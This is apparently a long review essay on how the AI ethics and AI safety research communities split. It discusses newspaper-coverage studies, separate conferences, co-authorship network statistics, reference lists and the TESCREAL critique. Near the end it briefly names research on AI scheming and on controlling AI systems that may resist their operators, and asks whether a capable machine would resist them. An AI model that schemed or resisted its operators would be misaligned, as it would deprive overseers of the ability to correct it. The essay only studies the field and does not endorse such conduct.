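Headlines about one letter may not reflect how often each concern appeared in the news overall. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph and ticked any hopes or concerns they saw in it, and one tick was enough to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military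 uses of AI, about 81% of the ticked paragraphs did express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed the false positives but missed 41% of the true cases.

Fast and Horvitz found that loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, but its share of articles on AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about jobs had also risen sharply. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Fast and Horvitz had no category for bias. Their closest category, "absence of appropriate ethics", was for machines that lack moral reasoning, and their example was a passage about Musk's and Hawking's worries.

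*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers a sample of 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of them and risks in 47.6%. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job loss and privacy. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, threats of 34 and ethics of 25. Journalists wrote about misuse, jobs and privacy in fairly specific terms, but were vague about threats to human existence. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. Business people were a source in 64.7% of the articles and scientists in 29.1%, which gives some support to Galanos's complaint about missing experts. The yearly percentages imply that only about 24 of the articles date from 2015, so the study provides little evidence about the months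 after San Juan.

Coverage looks different in a sample limited to articles about ethics. In *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) searched for English-language articles from 2013 to October 2018 in which a term for AI appeared within two words of a term for ethics or morals, and kept 254. More than half were from 2018. Prejudice was the most common issue, appearing in 57 articles, followed by privacy in 55. Job loss appeared in 39. The tone was mostly neutral, even on jobs. The search would miss a story about superintelligence that never mentioned ethics or morals, so the sample probably understates that concern.

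The largest study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 125,567 American articles on AI from 2012 to 2020 for the stock phrases of four storylines. "World Without Work" appeared in 688 articles and "Killer Robots" in 480. As a share of AI coverage, both peaked in 2015, the year of the San Juan conference and the two open letters. The search for "Killer Robots" included the phrases "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so its count combines articles about weapons with articles about extinction. Those articles mentioned Musk more than any other person.

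| Study | Job loss | Bias | Loss of control or extinction | Concerns in the same article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Rising sharply | No category | 231 mentions | Not reported |
| Chuan and colleagues | Among the top three risks | Outside the top three | Vague when mentioned | Not reported |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | 39 of 254 articles | 57 of 254 | Outside the top five issues | 14 of the 45 articles on transparency also covered prejudice |
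| Imbrie and colleagues | 688 articles | Left for future research | 480, including weapons | Little overlap between storylines |

The last column, which bears on joint events, is nearly empty. Imbrie and colleagues call the overlap low without giving a total, but their counts allow an estimate. The four storylines appear 3,540 times in 3,207 articles, so at most 333 of those articles, about one in ten, combined two or more. A story that put jobs and killer robots side by side, as Metz did with jobs and Skynet, was therefore unusual. Over 95% of all the articles studied used none of the four storylines. Most AI news was about companies and products, so researchers who complained that the newspapers were full of doom were describing a small part of the coverage.

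### Created, enlarged or recorded

The quarrel over superintelligence began before the joint events, so press coverage of those events did not create it. In *The Myth Of AI*, in 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier spent an hour criticizing the fear of intelligent machines, months before the San Juan conference. The style of coverage was also older. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 New York Times article on an earlier meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. The article led with the loss of human control, then mentioned subjects ranging from warfare to customer service.

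Lanier's case suggests that the press enlarged the quarrel. According to his interviewer, he was thinking that day about news reports of Musk's and Hawking's comments. Musk and Hawking had also prompted Ng's remark about Mars. Critics were reacting to the safety argument as celebrities put it and headline writers reported it, which was easier to ridicule than Bostrom's book or the research priorities. Closing the San Juan conference to the public made this worse, because anyone left out had only the public version to go on. Kate Crawford, who wasn't in San Juan, may have got her picture of such conferences from the newspapers before she complained about them in 2016, but she doesn't cite any report of one.

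The case is weaker for the split between AI ethics and AI safety in particular. The coverage contrasted superintelligence with jobs, and the people quoted on either side were mostly AI researchers, entrepreneurs and economists. Bias researchers rarely appeared until newspapers began to cover ethics heavily in 2018. By then the 2014 fairness workshop and the AI Now Institute had their own audiences.

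Nobody seems to have asked bias researchers what they had read about these conferences and whether it put them off. Nor has anyone coded articles for whether they mention bias and extinction together and, if so, whether they treat them as rivals. Comparing coverage of mixed and separate meetings would also help. If "the real threat" headlines were just as common after the White House's separate workshops, mixed programmes did not cause them. Weld's column, written for the Seattle workshop on law and governance, is weak evidence that mixed programmes were not the cause.

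## Separate conferences and who publishes with whom

In February 2018, fairness researchers from the annual workshop that Barocas and Hardt had started in Montreal in 2014 launched a full conference of their own in New York. It was called FAT*, for fairness, accountability and transparency, and is now called FAccT. One of its first papers was *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

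The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also new, had met in New Orleans a few weeks earlier. Two computing societies, the AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery, ran it, and it had the same name as the AAAI workshop in Phoenix in 2016. Its four chairs came from AI, economics, law and philosophy, and three of them had links to the joint events. Francesca Rossi had sat on a panel in San Juan, Jason Furman had given the speech on jobs at the White House workshop in New York, and the philosopher Huw Price had co-founded CSER, one of San Juan's supporters. The fourth chair was the law professor Gary Marchant. The first programme included a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the dangers of describing AI development as a race.

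AIES is the obvious candidate for a lasting venue that the joint events created for both communities, but it doesn't seem to have stayed very mixed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found only 63 safety papers among the 1,708 that AIES, FAccT and a smaller conference on equity published from 2020 to 2025. Even if all 63 had appeared at AIES, they would make up about 8% of its papers. The study's narrow definition of safety leaves out most work on reliability, so a broader one would give a higher figure. But researchers who study the two fields now routinely treat AIES as an ethics venue.

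### Where the safety papers went

Safety researchers mostly sent their papers to the big general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Silva and Oduro found 97.1% of the safety papers in their sample there. Much other safety work never went through a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and that its researchers often release new results as preprints or blog posts. They had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to collect a sample of safety papers.

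There were also few safety papers to submit to conferences. In 2020, the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers, out of nearly 7,000. The numbers for 2018 were probably smaller, so there could hardly have been a shared literature for the founders of FAT* to leave.

The new conferences didn't take ethics research out of the general ones, either. About two thirds of the ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at the same general conferences as the safety papers, and the share at specialised ethics venues fell from 40% in the first half of the period to 32% in the second. This counts against the idea that separate conferences alone keep the communities apart. But sharing a venue means less at a conference as large as NeurIPS, which had hosted both the fairness workshop and Algorithms Among Us and accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025.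 It is much easier to avoid the other side there than it would have been in San Juan.

### Two reference lists

The large studies of publications start in 2018 or 2020, after most of the joint events. The reference list of one well-known safety paper gives limited evidence about earlier citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites 170 works, of which six (3.5%) are about fairness, including Dwork and colleagues' 2011 definition. All six appear on one line in a list of related problems near the end. Amodei and colleagues write that "fruitful intersection is likely to exist" between those problems and their own, but they don't look for it.

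"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) includes distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, among its five problems. It suggests building a speech recogniser that detects when its transcriptions are uncertain as an experiment. The paper says that current systems do badly on noisy and accented speech and are usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. A bias researcher looking at the same errors would have asked whose accents were missing from the training data.

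Amodei and colleagues also cite Percy Liang's talk at the Montreal symposium, the open letter from San Juan and the research priorities attached to it, all of which came from the joint events. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme. Liang and Dwork had sat on the same panel six months before the paper, which gives a passage to Liang's subject but only a line to Dwork's. The events therefore influenced research, but mostly on the safety side.

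However, the paper didn't come from Bostrom's circle. Amodei and colleagues devote one paragraph, with eleven references, to what they call the "futurist community". They describe some of its work as more philosophical than theirs and not much concerned with modern machine learning. They also cite Neil Lawrence's discussion of *Superintelligence* as a criticism of imprecise speculation.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) replied from the AI Now Institute in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They took three of the five problems and looked for a real failure that matched each. They wrote the paper for a workshop and released it later, and its newest references date from 2020.

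Their best examples are two car crashes. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was distracted by a phone. Safety researchers call this problem "absent supervision", and the obvious remedy is a plan for when the supervisor isn't paying attention. Uber had such a plan, since managers could check on operators after the fact, but "they rarely did so", and federal investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, the driver of a Tesla could have taken over from the car at any time, the kind of interruptibility safety researchers had worked on, but he had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

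In both cases the safety mechanism worked but people failed to use it, so a better objective function or off switch would not have been enough.

The third case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Doctors then revised the lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug, on evidence that included just four lung cancer patients. Watson's recommendations did not change, because four cases have almost no effect on a system that learns from large amounts of data.

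Raji and Dobbe's treatment of side effects is less convincing as a criticism. They discuss Netflix, which released customers' viewing records to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over privacy. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harm that the designer didn't intend, so a company that knowingly trades its customers' privacy for accuracy hasn't had an accident. Raji and Dobbe object partly to this definition, which they think assumes "benevolent designer intent" and so leaves out harms that a company accepts because they fall on other people. Dobbe (2025) makes the same complaint in the title of a response to the International AI Safety Report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

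Of the roughly 35 works that Raji and Dobbe cite, three are by safety researchers, or about 9%. Neither this figure nor the 3.5% is strong evidence, because two papers are a tiny sample and any reply to a safety paper has to cite it. The paper's use of its citations matters more. Raji and Dobbe argue with a safety paper throughout, while Amodei and colleagues list their six fairness references. Raji and Dobbe's approach is close to critical bridging, and it came from an institute whose founding meeting had left superintelligence off the programme.

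Raji and Dobbe also cite a paper from the 2016 fairness workshop, by Barocas, Crawford and others, on the ethics of AI systems that experiment in order to learn. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that June, includes the dangers of such experimentation as one of its five problems, under the name "safe exploration". The two communities were working on the same problem in the same year, in different places.

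### How to measure a split between co-authors

The most detailed evidence on who writes with whom is from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety, including FAccT and AIES.
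2. They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442.
4. They sorted the papers by keyword. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety (2,874), papers with only ethics terms as ethics (2,959), and papers with both as mixed (609).
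5. They labelled each author in the same way, from all of that author's papers, and left out everyone with a single paper. This left 4,564 authors.
6. They drew a link between any two authors who had written a paper together.

Adding the language model was sensible, because in a test the keywords alone had produced false positives for 41% of papers on safety and 56% on ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with it more than 90% of the time. But the final labels still depend on the keywords, some of which are debatable. For instance, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count towards safety.

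To illustrate the measures, suppose Ana, Ben and Cai work on safety, and Dev, Eva and Fay work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Cai have all written with one another. Dev has written with Eva and with Fay, and Cai has written one paper with Dev. This network has six links.

- Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here it is five out of six, or 83%. Among the four links that involve a safety author it is 75%, and among the three that involve an ethics author it is 67%.
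- Bridge concentration is the share of shortest routes between the two groups that pass through the best-connected authors. There are nine ways to pair a safety author with an ethics author, and every route runs through Cai or Dev or both. These two therefore carry 100%.
- Reachability is the share of pairs who can reach each other within a given number of links. Within two links, all pairs inside each group can do so, but only five of the nine cross-group pairs, or 56%.

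Roytburg and Miller's homophily figures are almost identical to the ones in this example: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

Researchers judge such numbers by comparing them with a null model, a randomised version of the network. One kind keeps the links and assigns the labels at random. In the small network, homophily would then average 40%, and one assignment in ten would reproduce the original 83%, so six people are too few to rule out chance. With thousands of authors and 1,000 random assignments, Roytburg and Miller found that chance would almost never produce a figure as high as theirs. Their other null model, which keeps each author's number of links but changes whom those links lead to, gave the same result.

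### Why 83% is probably too high

Roytburg and Miller label authors using the same papers that link them to their coauthors, and neither null model corrects for this. Suppose two people write a safety paper together, and each has written one other paper with someone else. Each counts as a safety author if their other paper is also on safety, and as mixed if it is on ethics. If both are specialists, they must therefore both be safety specialists, even if they chose each other without regard to field.

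High homophily is therefore partly a result of how authors are labelled. Assigning authors' labels at random breaks the connection between sharing a paper and sharing a label, so it understates how much homophily would arise by chance. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them.

A pure safety author could never have a link to a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. But about one in six links in the results connects the two groups. The three homophily figures are also exactly consistent with each other only if every link is safety to safety, ethics to ethics, or safety to ethics. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have sorted at least some mixed authors into the two groups, so their description of the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics"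 is too strong.

Mixed authors deserve more attention than the paper gives them. They make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers, compared with 27% for safety and 22% for ethics. Since fewer than one paper in ten is mixed, many of these people have probably written separate papers on each subject. A single stray keyword can cause a specialist to be counted as mixed, so the true share may be lower. Still, a majority of mixed authors is hard to reconcile with two completely separate fields.

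### A few well-connected people

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few authors hold the two groups together. The table compares the real network with both null models.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group routes through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Cross-group routes through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |
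| Safety–ethics pairs within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

The top 1% of researchers, about 46 people, carry 58% of the routes. They would carry 52.9% even if the ethics and safety labels were meaningless, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific researchers connect everybody. Only about five percentage points are related to ethics and safety. For the top 5% of researchers, the difference is under two points.

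Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile and write that they collapse faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors are removed, but their own figures don't support this. After 200 authors are removed, the top 5%'s share of the routes falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. The top 1%'s share drops to zero after 100 removals in the real network and both null models, probably because the top 1% are among the authors removed.

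Reachability is better evidence of a split. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. The gap is real but modest, and the way authors are labelled may have widened it. Safety authors are also more closely connected to each other than ethics authors are, with 23.6% of safety pairs within five links but only 15.0% of ethics pairs. Two randomly chosen ethics researchers are therefore slightly less likely to be within five links of each other than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are. One might expect ethics to be a looser network, since the field includes lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists.

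### No measurement from before the events

None of this can show how the joint events affected the split, because the data begin in 2020. The 2026 version of Roytburg and Miller's paper lists 510 papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024. About two thirds of the total date from 2023 or later, so the network mainly reflects research after the release of ChatGPT. A single measurement taken after the events can't show whether the communities were further apart or closer together in 2015, so the events may have helped either to bring them together or to separate them.

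The missing study wouldn't be especially hard to do, because the guest lists from San Juan and Asilomar are public and bibliographic databases go back well before 2014. Someone could count how often guests wrote with members of the other community in the five years before a conference and the five years after it, and do the same for similar researchers who didn't attend. Because the guest lists included so few bias researchers, the study would provide more evidence about economists, lawyers and mainstream AI researchers than about fairness researchers.

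Co-authorship also misses people who read each other's work without writing together. Raji and Dobbe's paper would add one link to the network, between two colleagues at the same institute, although it engages with safety research more closely than most joint papers do. Citations would capture that engagement, but a citation can be praise, criticism or politeness.

### How often papers engage with the other field

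Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of 1,775 ethics papers (the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 to mid-2025) and 1,780 safety papers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field and from 1 to 4 for integration, using the full text of all but 19. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the papers split between the four modes as follows.

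| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 papers (1.4%) | 48 papers (2.7%) | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | 21 papers (1.2%) | 38 papers (2.1%) | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | 26 papers (1.5%) | 6 papers (0.3%) | 32 papers |

Most of the 95.4% probably reflects specialisation rather than contempt, since three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparison, such as how often computer vision papers engage with robotics papers, so it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual.

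Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, while safety papers are about twice as likely to present the two sets of concerns side by side or combine them. In a 2022 paper that rejects the safety framing, Raji and coauthors argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack. Raji also contributed to a paper that connects the two fields.

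This doesn't prove that safety researchers are the friendlier group. The ethics sample comes entirely from two conferences that welcome social criticism, while the safety sample comes largely from laboratories and technical authors. A safety researcher with a low opinion of ethics research is more likely to say so on a forum or social media, which the study didn't cover, than in a technical paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also count every AIES paper as ethics, including any by safety researchers.

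The model's scores are another weak point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are no longer an independent check. The 272 papers also included only 100 of the more than 3,300 that the model had classed as disengaged, so it may have missed some papers that connect the two fields. With only 32 confronting papers in all, a few errors could noticeably change the results.

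Bridging and confronting papers are mostly about the same topics, usually values and seldom engineering. Roughly 30% of each group discusses normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers, and methods for teaching an AI system what people value are similarly over-represented in both. A bridging paper might use a safety technique to build values into a system and discuss whose values they should be, while a confronting paper might argue that nobody can combine contested values into a single target. None of the 91 papers in these two groups deals with robustness against attacks, which is a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers.

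### Who gets hurt in safety papers

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences and found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. That share of safety abstracts hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while the annual number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 and overtook the number of ethics papers.

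Part of the gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, so most of it can be expected to mention such harms. They also don't count an abstract as mentioning harm if it refers only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content" in general, so a paper on preventing human extinction could be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

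Their findings on race depend less on these choices. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and Silva and Oduro coded the vocabulary separately from the field. Some of the full papers may discuss race, but researchers put what they think matters most in the abstract. Silva and Oduro attribute the lack of attention to race to the safety movement's intellectual roots, including eugenics. Counting words in abstracts can't test that explanation, since a technical paper on how a network stores information wouldn't mention race whatever its authors' intellectual roots.

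Few of the safety papers are about catastrophe either. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, mainly concern scheming, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that may resist. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or trying to make models misbehave so that developers can fix the flaws. Most of the safety research presented at the conferences after Crawford's 2016 complaint is about neither superintelligence nor discrimination.

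Some of it still affects discrimination. For example, a filter that blocks toxic language can also block ordinary African American English. Silva and Oduro list studies from six conferences between 2020 and 2025 that found such harm from filters, hate-speech detectors or alignment training. All the studies present it as an ethical problem. Four of the six conferences were general AI or language conferences, where most safety researchers also publish.

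## What participants did next, and other explanations of the split

Co-authorship counts can't show whether a conference changed a particular person's mind. The later careers of attendees are more direct evidence, though patchy. The eight people in the table were not chosen at random. All are prominent and left a public record, so they probably arrived with firmer opinions than the average attendee.

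| Person | Joint events | What they did later |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Calo | San Juan, Asilomar | Went on criticising the attention that extinction receives |
| Meredith Whittaker | Asilomar | Co-founded the AI Now Institute; dismissed existential risk in 2023 |
| Thomas Dietterich | San Juan, Montreal, Phoenix | Signed a letter by presidents of the AAAI |
| Francesca Rossi | San Juan | Co-chaired the first AIES conference; signed the presidents' letter |
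| Bart Selman | San Juan, Asilomar | Signed the presidents' letter and the 2023 call for a pause in AI training |
| Stuart Russell | San Juan, New York, Asilomar | Signed the call for a pause; served as president of an association for safe and ethical AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Asilomar | Signed the call for a pause |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Asilomar | Co-wrote a proposal to connect the two fields |

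Nobody listed in the table moved from one community to the other. Six years after Asilomar, Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström quotes the remark with some exasperation.

Selman's views may have changed the most. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that superintelligence was not much of a worry for AI researchers. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If his opinion did change, GPT-4 is a likelier reason than a conference eight years earlier.

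He also signed a milder letter from 19 current, past and future presidents of the AAAI, published during Rossi's presidency, between 2022 and 2024. At least five of them had taken part in or helped organise the San Juan conference. The presidents list errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, misuse and lost jobs, but not extinction. They encourage research on "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI" and want it to build on existing conferences and workshops, but don't name any.

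The call for a pause does cite the principles from the Asilomar conference as a widely endorsed standard that AI developers were failing to meet. But citing a conference's principles is different from crediting the conference with one's opinions, and none of the eight seems to have said publicly that a joint event changed how they saw the other community. Recollections from Cynthia Dwork, Wendell Wallach and Heather Roff would be more useful, since they worked mainly on ethics and shared a programme with Bostrom, but they don't seem to have published any.

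The philosopher Émile Torres did change sides. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres describes spending ten years in the movement around AI safety, much of it on safety research, before turning to ethics and social justice. Torres objects to the movement's ideology and mentions no conference in describing the change.

### Three plans for reconciliation

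While the split was developing, several insiders proposed ways to mend it, and their proposals show what they thought it was about. One was Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018; first published online in 2017) divides AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists".

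Baum attributes the split to different starting points. Futurists start with a type of effect, such as the end of civilisation, and ask whether AI could cause it, while presentists start with existing AI and ask what it does to people. Baum traces much of the futurists' concern to the principle that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. He finds it ironic that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias, a problem futurists neglect because its effects on the far future may be small.

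Baum proposes to remedy the split by dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. This would put Kate Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. Baum gives the societalists three shared tasks: persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, finding technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and improving policy. He concedes that emphasising near-term AI will often be useful, because more researchers and officials are interested in it.

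Baum's presentists are a mixed group, though. They include Crawford, but also Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, and most are AI researchers who avoid speculation partly to protect their respectability. The dispute he was trying to settle therefore only partly overlaps with the one between AI ethics and AI safety. He cites the White House workshops as a place where the division was visible, not as its cause. He thinks it worsened because of advances in deep learning and because Bostrom's book, celebrities and activists such as the Future of Life Institute brought a burst of attention to long-term AI. The institute's conferences were part of that activity, so his account implies that they contributed to the division, but probably only a little.

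In 2019 Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a short comment in Nature Machine Intelligence on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. They argued that people had mistaken connected problems for separate ones and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections, much as Prunkl and Whittlestone urged a year later. Häggström cites them for stressing the grey areas and continuities between the fields.

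Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, writing in 2021, saw real differences of perspective between the two sides but thought they could cooperate on policy without agreeing about the underlying questions. They borrowed an idea from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had already worked this way. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, such an agreement is closer to compartmentalized coexistence than to critical bridging, because people can sign it without resolving their main disagreement.

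Baum and Ó hÉigeartaigh both came from organisations that study catastrophic risks. Proposals to reconcile the two groups may have been more common among safety researchers, or bias researchers may have seen less to gain from accepting them.

### Different training and different evidence

One explanation is that the two communities grew out of different fields. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, later taken up by a close-knit community worried about existential risk. In many cases, they write, the two communities had never interacted substantially, so they talked past each other.

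The two fields also use different vocabularies. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* notes that safety researchers talk about agents, incentives and utility functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is), while ethics researchers talk about fairness and accountability. It finds that these differences hardly matter to the policies each side recommends. If so, the difference in disciplines does more to explain why the two groups had separate conferences than why they were angry with each other.

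In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) sees a deeper disagreement about what an AI system is. Functionalists treat a model as a predictor they can test in isolation. Constructivists ask how people and institutions give its outputs meaning, so they learn little from a test score alone. Johnson accepts that competition and money contribute to the divide but doesn't think they fully explain it.

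There is some survey evidence for a difference in standards. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked how useful studies with human participants would be for examining various risks, compared with methods such as automated tests. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated studies with human participants 0.74 points higher on average. Technical researchers also preferred them, but the difference was 0.32 points smaller.

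In the interviews, one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained of an "obsession with scaling" and said that careful work with ten people can teach a lot. Cost also matters. One interviewee had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some objections to studying people that seem philosophical may instead be due to small budgets.

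### Separate money and effective altruism

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes how AI safety became a community as well as a research subject. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, a typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a technology company. She reads safety papers posted by other members in her spare time, and she could do all this without meeting anyone who studies biased credit scores.

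Ahmed and her colleagues date the community to the early 2000s, well before San Juan. Its funding grew quickly in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, supported it through a fund attached to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from the fund to get out of a semester's teaching and didn't look into the fund's purpose. Some people she met wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

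She also recalled asking her co-authors whether the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community kept growing. That is decent evidence that the community didn't depend on any one donor, although it did have other donors.

Separate funding has drawbacks for safety researchers as well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers see the safety field as a better organised rival that recruits students and places sympathetic people in influential positions, while safety researchers dispute that the imbalance exists.

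This explanation is not fully independent of the joint events, because safety funders paid for several of them. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, helped fund the San Juan conference. Separate funding for safety could have produced both the separate community and the conferences where it met other people.

### Race, gender and Google

Crawford pointed out in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, made a similar complaint about effective altruism, which she called "an overwhelmingly white male group". The argument is partly about judgement. Bristow and colleagues report that people on the ethics side suspect that those from similar, comfortable backgrounds will overlook harms they are unlikely to suffer, however impartial they try to be.

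Status also affects what people choose to study. A woman in a theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human participants because her colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research". We can't tell from one remark how common this is, but status could sort people into fields this way before they meet at a conference.

Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, worked on AI ethics at Google until December 2020. She left after a dispute with the company over a paper on the risks of large language models, systems that predict the next word of a text. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She later discussed the paper with Julia Angwin, a journalist who had co-written the ProPublica investigation of reoffending scores.

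This dispute could have worsened relations with the safety community even if that community took no part, because many safety researchers worked for or with the companies that ethics researchers now distrusted. Bristow and colleagues record the grievance that firms had penalised people for raising algorithmic harms and then invested in alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals. By the time of the dispute, though, FAccT was almost three years old and the Future of Life Institute had already held its least mixed conference.

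### The TESCREAL critique and replies to it

Gebru and Torres later wrote a hostile account of where AI safety comes from. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They believe these movements share a hope that technology will remake humanity and spread it through space. *DAIR's The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, sets out their argument that the drive to build AGI can be traced to Anglo-American eugenics and that the language of safety helps AGI's builders escape accountability.

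Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Torres's account, DeepMind's founders already believed that AGI would be the pivotal event in history, and Google later bought the company because it hoped to make money. This would explain why some ethics researchers treat safety researchers as a branch of the industry rather than as fellow critics of it. Conferences would then explain little of the split, since the companies and the movement would already have been allied before San Juan.

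Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers call the critique unfair, and that people inside and outside the field say it lumps together distinct ideas. They also report the reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who worry about it believe. This last point seems right about the risk itself. An idea's origins may be a reason to look harder at who funds it and who benefits, but they can't show whether a capable machine would resist its operators.

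Torres also claims that without these ideologies hardly anyone would be talking about AGI now. Baum's history makes that doubtful. Decades before effective altruism existed, Marvin Minsky and other early researchers expected human-level AI soon, and the mathematician I. J. Good warned of self-improving machines in 1965.

### The letters of 2023

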